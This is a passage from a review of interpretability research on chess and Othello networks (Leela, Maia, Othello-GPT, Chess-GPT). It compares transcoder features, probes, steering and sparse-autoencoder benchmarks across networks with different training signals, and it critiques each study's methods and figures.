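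In 2024, Poupart applied contrastive sparse autoencoders to Leela to compare the features of optimal lines of play with those of inferior ones. Lin and colleagues consider this and similar earlier work too local, because it examines activations at particular points and doesn't trace the computation from input to output.

To trace it, they trained sparse replacements for the MLP and attention in each of the 15 layers. Transcoders imitate the MLPs, and Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) replaces each layer's attention heads with many very simple ones. Each simple head passes a single number between squares, so researchers can see both where a feature is active and which squares the information came from. The 30 replacements have 16,384 features each, or 491,520 in total, and each replacement has 30 features active on each square.

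Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for consistency, which is how much the positions that activate a feature have in common. The players didn't know which method had produced each feature.

| Type of unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

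Lin and colleagues hid where the information came from to keep the comparison blind. The attention features might have scored higher if the players had seen it. The gap between features and neurons is large enough to be convincing, even with three raters. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the study reports only averages, not the number of features rated or how much the players agreed. The low complexity scores suggest that many of the consistent features represent fairly simple things.

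### Precision and recall

For some features, Lin and colleagues also wrote the description as an exact rule and tested it on many positions. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 squares, 90 of which hold an enemy rook, and the sample contains 300 enemy rooks. The rule "enemy rook" then has a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 30 per cent.

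| Description | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Opponent's knight | Transcoder | 100% | 100% |
| Piece that the player's pawn can capture | Transcoder | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Target square of the network's favourite move | Transcoder | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square that the player's knight can reach | Attention | 100% | 61.3% |
| Exchange of queens | Transcoder | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Check that costs the player a rook or queen | Transcoder | 71.5% | 11.6% |
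| Checkmate threat by the opponent's queen | Transcoder | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as the king's | Attention | 100% | 8.6% |
| Square that the favourite move starts from | Transcoder | 88.0% | 1.7% |

High precision with low recall means that the description is true whenever the feature is active but doesn't reliably predict when it will be active. The feature for squares of the king's colour is never active on the wrong colour, but it is inactive on more than 90% of the squares that fit. Its activity must also depend on some condition that the description leaves out.

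Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several narrow features divide up a broad concept. One feature might respond to a queen's mating threats along a file and another to those along a diagonal, so the description "mating threat" would be too broad for either. If so, better descriptions exist but nobody has found them. Low precision, by contrast, means that a feature is active in cases its description doesn't cover. A third of the activity of the feature for the opponent's mating threats falls outside its description, although Lin and colleagues think that weak, irrelevant activations make precision look worse than it is.

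Precision also depends on how common the described thing is. Half of all squares have the king's colour, so a feature active at random would reach 50 per cent for that description. Mating threats are rare, so a random feature would score far lower for them, and 67 per cent is well above chance. Overall, the descriptions fit best for the positions and movements of pieces and considerably less well for tactics.

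### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues also traced how features lead to a move. They removed active features one at a time, measured the effect on the move's probability and on later features, and kept the most influential ones as a network of causes. In their main example, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. Its top move, at 35.8 per cent, is to capture a knight on g7 with a pawn, and it gives 26.1 per cent to a queen capture on d7.

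Some of the features do what their descriptions suggest. White's bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7, and three attention features carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection lowered the probability of mate from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. Another feature marks squares that a black rook defends along its rank, and it is correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, lowered the probability of mate to 9.3 per cent.

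The researchers traced the network's hesitation to White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of mate to 91.7 per cent. Leaving it on the board but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6 per cent. According to Lin and colleagues, the pawn makes the network treat White's queen as protected and White's defence as stable, which biases it towards cautious moves. They call this "defensive fixation".

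The evidence that the pawn matters is strong, but the explanation of why is weaker. Removing the feature that detects a pawn should have much the same effect as removing the pawn, so this experiment mainly confirms what the feature represents. The intermediate steps have far smaller effects. One is a feature for queen exchanges, which tends to be more active when the queen is protected. Suppressing it raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points. Another is a feature for checks by enemy rooks and queens, which moves from g2 to g7 when the pawn feature is removed. Copying it to g7 in the original position lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Most of the rise of about 62 points therefore remains unexplained. The network's preferred move is also a capture with check, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the network is being cautious.

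Sandmann and colleagues found a bias towards safety across thousands of puzzles in a different network, which makes it a more plausible explanation for this failure. But BT4 misses only about one mate-in-one puzzle in 250, so a single failure can't show how often this bias is the cause.

### How much of the network the features cover

The coverage results are incomplete. Lin and colleagues report that each replacement layer explains more than 60 per cent of the variance in the output of the part it imitates, with the lowest figures for attention layers in the middle of the network. They tested the replacements separately and didn't measure how well the network would play with all of them in place.

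Even with a good reconstruction, someone still has to understand the features. The table of tested descriptions covers 21 features, fewer than one in 20,000, which Lin and colleagues selected as examples. They acknowledge that some features remain hard to interpret. Language models don't reliably describe the features, even when given the position and the squares where a feature is active, so people have to do much of the work by hand.

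The traced pathways include only a small part of the activity in a position. With 30 active features on each of the 64 squares in each of 30 replacement layers, a position has 57,600 feature activations, and the main example keeps the 200 that most influence each move. These may account for most of the effect, but the study does not report what share they account for.

But the pathways for different moves overlap little, which should make them easier to study. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two moves the network rated highest. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7 per cent of the distinct features in the two sets combined, compared with 0.17 per cent for features chosen at random. The network therefore seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel, so a researcher can study the pathways for one move without first understanding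 the others.

Nearly all the worked examples are tactical, with a checkmate or the threat of one near. In one more complex case, BT4 correctly favors a knight sacrifice that even a strong human player might miss. The pathway includes a future mating threat and two positional aims, opening a file for a rook and helping a bishop develop, but it omits the coordination of White's knights. Long-term plans, such as the slow regrouping that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero's play, would be a harder test, but Lin and colleagues did not trace any.

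## Chess networks trained on human moves or engine scores

AlphaZero and Leela show that a chess network can be readable without learning from human moves, but not whether human moves would have made it more readable. A better test keeps the game the same and changes the training signal. Researchers have found human concepts both in networks trained to predict people's moves and in one trained to reproduce a stronger program's scores. So far there is no sign that human moves make a chess network easier to read than self-play does, but the studies differ so much in method that they could have missed a moderate difference.

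### Maia and its successors

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a network with AlphaZero's design on human games from Lichess instead of self-play. The network, Maia, learns to predict the move a person made, good or bad, so it is a test of human-made data rather than human text. They trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. Maia picks moves without search, because even a little search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

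The Maia versions predicted up to 52.9 per cent of people's moves. The best version of Leela reached 46 per cent, although it had trained only on its own games, and the best version of Stockfish reached 41 per cent. The strongest Leela chose the same move as the 1900-rated Maia in 63 per cent of positions, but the same move as Stockfish in only 47 per cent. So self-play had led to moves fairly similar to people's. Similar moves don't require similar internals, though, and in many positions any decent player can see the right move.

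*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions with one network of 23 million parameters that takes the players' ratings as an input. Twelve convolutional blocks process the position without using the ratings. Two attention blocks then combine the result with the ratings, which are grouped into 11 categories. A researcher can therefore keep the position and the weights fixed and change only the rating. Tang and colleagues also trained the network to output extra information, including the legal moves, any captured piece and whether the move gave check.

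*Chessformer* introduces Maia-3, which treats each square as a token, as newer Leela networks do. On one set of Lichess positions, it predicts 57.1 per cent of moves, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2. Its developers also used the design for Leela-CF, which they trained to match the results of searches in Leela's self-play games. Both networks learned by prediction, so their training differs mainly in whether people or a program chose the moves. They would make a good pair for comparing readability, but most of the interpretability work covers only Maia-3.

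### Concepts and skill levels

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies methods from the study of superhuman chess networks to networks that imitate people at different skill levels. Probes can decode human chess concepts from these networks too, and many concepts are easier to decode when the network imitates stronger players. Simpler concepts are clearest in the early layers, and complex ones emerge later. The mate threat follows a similar pattern in AlphaZero.

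All these networks learned from people, so human data alone can't explain why readability varies with skill. The convergence view can explain it, because concepts that help to win are more useful for predicting strong players' moves than weaker players' moves. But a supporter of the human-data view could reply that strong players use these concepts more, so their moves contain more information about the concepts.

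In Maia-2, a higher rating setting makes some concepts easier to read from the network but barely affects others. Following McGrath and colleagues' method, Tang and colleagues probed the network on 500,000 Lichess positions, just before and just after the two blocks that use the players' ratings. After these blocks, probes predicted Stockfish's total score and its bonuses and penalties for pieces better at higher rating settings. The setting made almost no difference to how well probes predicted two concepts closer to the rules, whether the player has two bishops and whether the player can capture the queen.

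The scores for Stockfish's evaluations were also lower after the rating blocks than before them. Tang and colleagues suggest the network may be adjusting for the imperfections of human players. An accurate evaluation is a poor guide to what a weak player will do next, so a network that predicts human moves may have to depart from it. Training on human data can therefore make a chess concept harder to find near the output.

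Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested Maia-2 for 172 yes-or-no concepts. Of these, 128 are about single squares, such as whether the player has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others cover king and queen safety, forks, pins, and structural facts such as a pair of bishops or control of an open file. For each concept, the researchers used up to 5,000 positions that had it and an equal number that did not, and trained a separate probe for each of the 11 rating settings.

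The probes were about 96 per cent accurate on average after both attention blocks, and accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at others. Those trained at the highest setting were still about 93 per cent accurate at the lowest.

Jiao and colleagues used only concepts that a program can compute from the current position without looking ahead, which may explain why their results seem to contradict the finding that decodability rises with skill. These concepts are more like the bishop pair than Stockfish's total score. When set to a low skill level, Maia-2 may still represent that a piece is under attack while evaluating the position as a weak player would. Maia-2 also learned from players of all strengths, so the result might be different for separate networks that each learned from players of one strength.

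The 96 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because Jiao and colleagues report no scores for the raw position or for an untrained network, and many of their concepts require little more than counting attackers and defenders. Maia-2's extra training outputs also helped it directly, since they included a list of the legal moves and 18 of the 172 concepts are about whether a player can make a particular legal capture. AlphaZero was not trained to list legal moves, so even a clear lead for Maia-2 on these concepts would not show that human moves were the cause.

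### Concepts behind the blunders

If Maia-2 still has these concepts at low ratings, something else must explain its weak play. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They define a blunder as a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. In 93.6 per cent of the positions, the blunder fails to deal with at least one of the 172 concepts, for instance by leaving a threatened piece where it is.

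They first retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move scores, separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough examples. In the lowest rating band, the share of positions in which Maia-2 found the best move rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The earlier layers stayed the same, so their activations must already have contained the information behind the better moves in a form that a weighted sum could use. Retraining the final layer only on activations from the highest setting worked almost as well, at 80.0 per cent.

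On positions that involved other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original layer in every rating band except the lowest, so they hadn't simply become better at chess in general. But a new final layer can use information that the original network ignores, so this experiment can't show how Maia-2 normally chooses its moves.

Steering tests that more directly. Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Maia-2 and, for each concept, found the features that best separated positions with the concept from positions without it. Amplifying these features raised the share of best moves in the lowest band from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent, while amplifying random features raised it to 16.3 per cent. So Maia-2 does well on the causal measure for at least some human concepts. But the researchers tuned the number of features and the strength of the change for each concept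 and rating setting, and Maia-2 still missed the best move more than half the time.

### Features and attention heads in Maia-3

The *Chessformer* team trained a transcoder on two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3. They found many features for familiar motifs such as forks and pins. Others were hard to interpret from the positions alone but became clear once the researchers saw which squares were active. The team annotated the first 20 features from each layer, which should be close to a random sample because the order of features is arbitrary. This is fairer than showing only the best examples, as Lin and colleagues did with their tested descriptions for Leela. But the team chose these two layers partly because early checks suggested they were the most interpretable, and they report no blind ratings or tests of the descriptions on new positions.

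They trained no transcoder on Leela-CF, but they examined attention in both networks. The design splits attention into a part that depends on the content of the squares and a part, called geometric attention bias, that supplies information about the geometry of the board. In one of Leela-CF's heads, the geometric part covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves in the endgame, when kings become more active. In Maia-3, the geometric part depends heavily on the starting square and much less on the position. People can interpret this part of both networks, but the developers built it into the design, so its readability may have little to do with the training signal.

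Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. The average depth of these effects is

D = Σ l · mₗ / Σ mₗ

where l is the number of the layer and mₗ is the total size of the changes from removing its heads. Suppose that only layers 2 and 6 matter, with effects of 3 and 1. The average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average becomes (2 × 3 + 6 × 3) / 6 = 4, although layer 2 does as much as before.

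The average depth increased with the rating for every type of move that Litman measured. Between the lowest and highest settings, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks of the king and queen, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for the same kind of fork by a pawn, bishop or rook. It rose less for quiet moves and blunders. Blunders became less probable as the rating went up, so growing confidence in a move can't fully explain the increase in depth.

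One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every setting. Two deeper heads grew four to eight times more important for knight forks, and at the highest setting they accounted for about 30 per cent of the total effect. One of these, in layer 5, seems to follow the way knights move. Jenner and colleagues found similar heads in the Leela network T82, but T82's input already marks how pieces move. Maia-3's input doesn't, so such heads can develop without that information, and they can come from training on either human games or self-play.

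Litman's results also complicate comparisons between networks. In Maia-3, the layers that matter most for a knight fork change with the rating setting, even though the weights stay the same. A researcher who compared two networks at one fixed layer could easily mistake a difference in where they process a concept for a difference in how readable they are.

### A transformer trained on engine scores

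In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about a network with a different training signal. Ruoss and colleagues built the network, a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. *Chessformer* describes their method as distilling a strong oracle, which means training a network to reproduce a stronger system's judgements. The oracle was almost certainly Stockfish, though Lomasov and colleagues don't discuss the training data.

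They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six strategic concepts, such as the knight outpost, a strong and well-protected square for a knight in enemy territory. The positions came from a published set of 1,500 that experts had chosen and labelled. They used three kinds of probe: one that finds a sparse direction in the activations, as Schut and colleagues did in AlphaZero, an ordinary linear probe for yes-or-no concepts, and a small neural network that takes the activations of all the tokens at once as input.

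With the sparse directions and the linear probe, accuracy reached 70 to 85 per cent in the early layers but had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent on balanced data. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, and that the representations become "alien" as the network optimises for good moves.

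They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in random places, so memorised openings don't help. The network plays far worse in this variant. The researchers collected 240 positions from strong players' Chess960 games, 40 for each concept, and players rated above 2200 labelled them. The table gives the results for sparse directions that the researchers fitted on standard positions.

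| Concept | Accuracy on standard chess | Accuracy on Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advance of the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advance of the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.2% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

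Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 per cent across all methods and take it as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their figures show a smaller drop. Across 18 comparisons (three kinds of probe for each of six concepts), accuracy falls by an average of 7.6 percentage points and at most 11.7, and only 4 comparisons show a drop of at least 10 points. As a share of the original accuracy, the drop reaches 10 per cent in 10 of the 18 comparisons, and the largest is 15 per cent.

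### Are the late layers alien?

Accuracy may fall in the late layers because the network has already used the concepts and discarded them, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for imbalance in AlphaZero. Stockfish's evaluations also become harder to decode after the rating blocks in Maia-2, which was trained only on human moves. Some concepts therefore become harder to decode towards the output in networks with all three training signals, so this decline alone does not show that a network is alien.

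Fading is particularly likely in Lomasov and colleagues' study because of the choice of activations. The network reads the position as text, followed by a token for a candidate move, and two of the three probes use only the activations of the token that scores this move. In the late layers that token may contain little apart from how good the move is, while the tokens for the board still contain the concept. The third probe, a small neural network, reads all the tokens and should detect the concept in that case, but its accuracy was only 57 to 67 per cent even on standard positions. In principle it could have matched the linear probe by ignoring every token but one, so its low scores suggest that it had too few examples to learn from.

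McGrath and colleagues usually trained a probe on 100,000 positions. Lomasov and colleagues had 1,500 standard positions for all their concepts together, and 1,024 activations per token. The Chess960 tests are even smaller. If a test used the 40 positions with a concept and 40 without it, an accuracy of 75 per cent would have a margin of error of 9 to 10 points, which is larger than most of the drops in accuracy. Accuracy dropped in all 18 cases, so some of the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

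The decline may come from the probes rather than the network. The researchers fitted the probes to standard chess positions and tested them on Chess960 positions, so a probe could fail because it had learned something that occurs alongside the concept in standard games, not the concept itself. When they fitted and tested probes on both kinds of position together, the sparse directions scored between 78 and 87 per cent. But most of those positions were standard, so this doesn't show that the concepts are equally clear in Chess960.

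The high scores in the early layers are also hard to interpret, because Lomasov and colleagues report no results for the raw input or an untrained network. A probe might recognise positions with advanced pawns just from the squares the pawns stand on, so high accuracy in layer 2 could mean only that the layer is still close to the input.

Lomasov and colleagues also see a conflict between strength and human concepts, but they compared layers of a single network and didn't measure how well it would play from each layer. Comparing copies of a network at different strengths is more informative, and in AlphaZero many concepts became easier to decode as play improved. Failing to find six concepts in the late layers can't show that those layers are alien. That would require examining what they do contain, for example by finding their features without labels and asking strong players to describe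 them.

### Comparing the training signals

The table lists the main results for each training signal. Leela counts as self-play here because no person chose the moves in its data.

| Measure | Human moves | Engine scores | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 172 simple concepts at about 96% accuracy in Maia-2, with no baseline | Six strategic concepts at up to 86% accuracy, lower in late layers, with no baseline | Many concepts in AlphaZero above the baselines, but several pawn concepts near zero |
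| Describable | Many features for forks, pins and other motifs in Maia-3, with no blind ratings | No study of features | Features in Leela that players rated 3.7 to 4.2 out of 5 for consistency |
| Causal | Steering corrects some of Maia-2's blunders | No test | Patching and steering change Leela's moves as expected, with no test in AlphaZero |
| Coverage | Reconstruction error of 1.6% for two layers of Maia-3 | No figure | More than 60% of the variance for each replacement layer in Leela |
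| Teachable | No test | No test | Four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's lines, with no control group |

Networks trained on human moves have no clear lead on any measure. The coverage figures appear to favor them, but researchers calculated those figures under different conditions. *Chessformer* reports a sparsity of 0.90 for Maia-3's transcoder. If this means that a tenth of the features are active at a time, the transcoder uses hundreds of features per square, while Lin and colleagues allowed only 30 in each of Leela's replacement layers. A reconstruction with more active features is usually more accurate but harder to follow.

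The choice of concepts also limits what the comparison can show. The ability to capture the queen is decodable in both AlphaZero and Maia-2, as expected for a fact so close to the rules. The pawn concepts that probes failed to find in AlphaZero would be a better test. If Maia-2 represents them clearly, it may have learned concepts about pawns that aren't needed to win. Jiao and colleagues include forks and pins that involve pawns, but not pawn structures such as doubled or isolated pawns.

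Maia-2 is about as large as the main body of AlphaZero's network, and both consist largely of convolutional blocks, so size should not be much of an obstacle to comparing them. The engine-score transformer is more than ten times as large as either network. Tang and colleagues used McGrath and colleagues' method on Maia-2, but they show results for only a few concepts and use a different score for yes-or-no concepts.

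Playing strength is harder to match. *Chessformer* reports tournaments between networks without search, in which the engine-score transformer was rated 2299 and Leela-CF 2374. These ratings are fairly close, but the transformer evaluates every legal move before choosing, whereas Leela-CF reached its rating with one evaluation per position. For networks that imitate people, a rating may be a poor guide to what they represent. At its lowest setting, Maia-2 plays badly because it predicts a weak player's mistakes, yet probes still find nearly all the simple concepts that they find at its highest setting. A self-play network with the same rating might play badly because it lacks those concepts.

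The choice of positions may favour Maia-2, because both networks were probed on human games, which only Maia-2 had trained on. A fair test would probe both networks on positions from both sources.

Comparing two small networks already trained for *Chessformer* would remove many of these differences. One has 4.0 million parameters and learned from Leela's self-play games, and the other has 4.9 million and learned from human moves. Both have eight layers and 256 activations per square. *Chessformer* uses them to compare ways of encoding the board's geometry and reports no probes or features for either.

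## Sequence models trained on game records and on DNA

The chess networks compared so far all receive the current position as input. A language model receives only a sequence of tokens and has to infer anything it represents about the world behind them. Researchers have trained networks in the same way on lists of game moves and on DNA, which contain no human language. People can read a good deal from these networks, so a network doesn't need training on human text to be decoded, described or steered. These studies give only partial evidence on whether such training makes a network more readable.

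### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but the colour of each disc depends on every later move that flipped it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where a player can place a disc. The input doesn't show which squares are neighbours, what the rules are or that there is a board. The trained network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Li and colleagues also trained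 a version on games that never used one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still 0.02 per cent, so it can't simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes on Othello-GPT to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7 per cent, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25 per cent. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

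They also tested whether the network uses this representation. They changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then ran the remaining layers. If the network uses the representation, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both missing and illegal moves, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

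### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concept. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not as black or white. A linear probe for black, white and empty reached at most 75 per cent accuracy, while one for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6 per cent.

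A little algebra shows why the change matters. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let s be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black if m × s = 1 and white if m × s = −1. Suppose the activations contain m and s. A linear probe computes

w₁m + w₂s + b

and should give a positive number for black and a negative number for white. A disc is black when m and s are both 1 or both −1, so w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b must both be positive. Adding them gives 2b > 0. A disc is white when m and s differ, so w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b must both be negative, which gives 2b < 0. No choice of weights can meet both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can combine m and s, which is probably why the nonlinear probe succeeded.

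Classifying discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white, also made steering simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer, which reduced the errors to 0.10 per position. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with only 0.02 errors. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, likewise found a linear representation of the opponent's discs that influences the network's moves.

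The rules are the same for both players, so finding a legal move only requires knowing which discs belong to the player whose turn it is and which to the opponent. Black and white seemed the obvious labels because a person watching a game sees those colours. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Their result also weakens any conclusion drawn from a failed probe, including the probes for pawn concepts that scored close to zero in AlphaZero. The network may lack the concept, or it may have a version that people would recognise at once if they thought to look for it.

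This can't excuse every failure, because a researcher who tries enough versions of a concept will eventually find one that fits by chance. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is strong because the probes work on new games and the directions they find control the network's moves.

### A board computed from many local rules

Othello-GPT has a simple way to find empty squares. A disc never leaves the board, so a square is empty if its token hasn't appeared yet. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves players have made, and a probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

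The colours of the discs are harder to work out. The obvious method is to replay the game and flip discs after every move, but that could take 60 steps and the network has only eight layers. Researchers who later analysed the network found that it seems to combine many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. For example, when a player places a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are already occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often but not always right, and later layers have to correct the mistakes. The researchers' best guess was that the whole method is a collection of such rules, but they could not exclude the possibility that the network also contains a more compact algorithm.

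The network seems to handle legal moves in a similar way. The same researchers found neurons in three of the layers that detect, almost perfectly, about three-quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for such neurons. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), it fits a decision tree to each neuron, which gives a logical description of when the neuron is active.

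Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a few simple facts may be enough to predict them. But changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and these simpler facts.

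These findings limit the claim that Othello-GPT has a model of its world. The network has a representation of the board that affects its moves, and the local rules don't contradict that. But this doesn't show that the network computes the board as a person would, by applying one general rule in every direction. Each local rule is readable, but a full explanation might need hundreds of them. Othello-GPT therefore does very well on the decodable and causal measures, but good coverage would take much more work.

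Othello-GPT also doesn't follow the rules perfectly. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to all illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could also separate three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and moving out of turn. The researchers didn't test whether the directions found by these probes affect the network's predictions.

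### Random games and human games

Li and colleagues trained one Othello-GPT on random games and a second on games from human championships. This is one of the few direct comparisons between human-made data and data without human choices, and the network trained on random games did better on every measure.

| Training data | Training games | Illegal top choices | Lowest error of a nonlinear board probe |
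|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random legal games | 20 million | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Human championship games | About 112,000 | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| None (untrained network) | 0 | 93.29% | 25.4% |

Cao and colleagues describe a further weakness, found by Vafa and colleagues, which shows that the championship network does not track the board reliably. When two different openings lead to the same board, the network may predict a move after one and reject it after the other. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid.

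But there were nearly 180 times as many random games as championship games, so human play may not explain the poorer result. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small. To test this, he trained networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The networks read the game notation one character at a time and learned to predict the next character.

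The larger of these Chess-GPT networks has 16 layers, and 99.8 per cent of its moves are legal. The smaller has 8 layers and reaches 99.6 per cent. Linear probes on the larger network identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network. Karvonen also picked a piece the network was about to move and removed it from the network's representation of the board, without changing the text. This raised the share of moves legal on the altered board from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent.

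Networks can therefore learn a readable board from enough human games. The comparison with Othello doesn't prove that dataset size was the only problem, because the two games and their notation also differ. Random games may also help by reaching a wider range of positions, as the diversity hypothesis would predict. Training identical networks on equal numbers of human and random Othello games could test this.

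Human games contain information about the players' skill, which random games can't. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating their skill helps Chess-GPT predict the next move. Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as an input, but Chess-GPT has to infer their strength from the moves. A linear probe on Chess-GPT could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network.

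To steer the network, Karvonen subtracted its average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games, then added the resulting direction to its activations while it played Stockfish at Stockfish's lowest level. This raised the network's win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent from the normal starting position, but from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent when the game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had made the network predict how weak players would play. Subtracting the direction made it play much worse from either start.

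This fits the human-data view well, since the network learned a concept about people from their choices, without any language. But finding this extra concept doesn't show that human data makes the rest of the network easier to read.

### Scoring features against a known board

Board games also help to test sparse autoencoders, because a program can check what is on the board. In language, it is hard to list the concepts that a good set of features should contain. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) defines roughly 1,000 properties that a program can compute. Most of the chess properties are whether a certain type of piece is on a certain square, which makes 768 for 12 types of piece and 64 squares. Others concern tactics, such as whether a piece is pinned. Othello has 128 properties, one for each colour on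 each square.

The researchers used the Othello-GPT that had learned from random games and an 8-layer Chess-GPT. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways, both based on the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A feature with a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 30 per cent has an F1 score of 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45. The first measure, which Karvonen and colleagues call coverage, takes the F1 score of the best-matching feature for each property and averages these scores. Their coverage is narrower than coverage as a measure of readability, because it concerns a chosen list of properties rather than the network's whole computation.

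The second measure, board reconstruction, uses many features together. The researchers first find every feature that is at least 95 per cent precise for some property. Whenever one of these features is active in a new position, they assume its property holds, then compare the resulting board with the real one. The table shows the best scores for pieces on squares.

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
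|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is an average, so many features that each match a property only partly can give the same score as a few perfect ones. A coverage of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that 48 per cent of the properties have a matching feature.

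Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because a feature can be precise without being complete. One chess feature is almost never active without a white knight on f3, and when it is strongly active, there is nearly always a black bishop on g4 too. The feature seems to represent a common arrangement of pieces, so it is inactive on many boards with a knight on f3 and scores badly on coverage, but it still helps to reconstruct the board. Strong chess players remember familiar arrangements better than random ones, so the feature may be closer to how people think about the board than a description in terms of single squares.

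The features detected some tactical concepts much better than others. Their F1 score was 0.92 for whether a player could capture en passant, a special pawn capture available for only one move, but only 0.20 for whether a piece was pinned.

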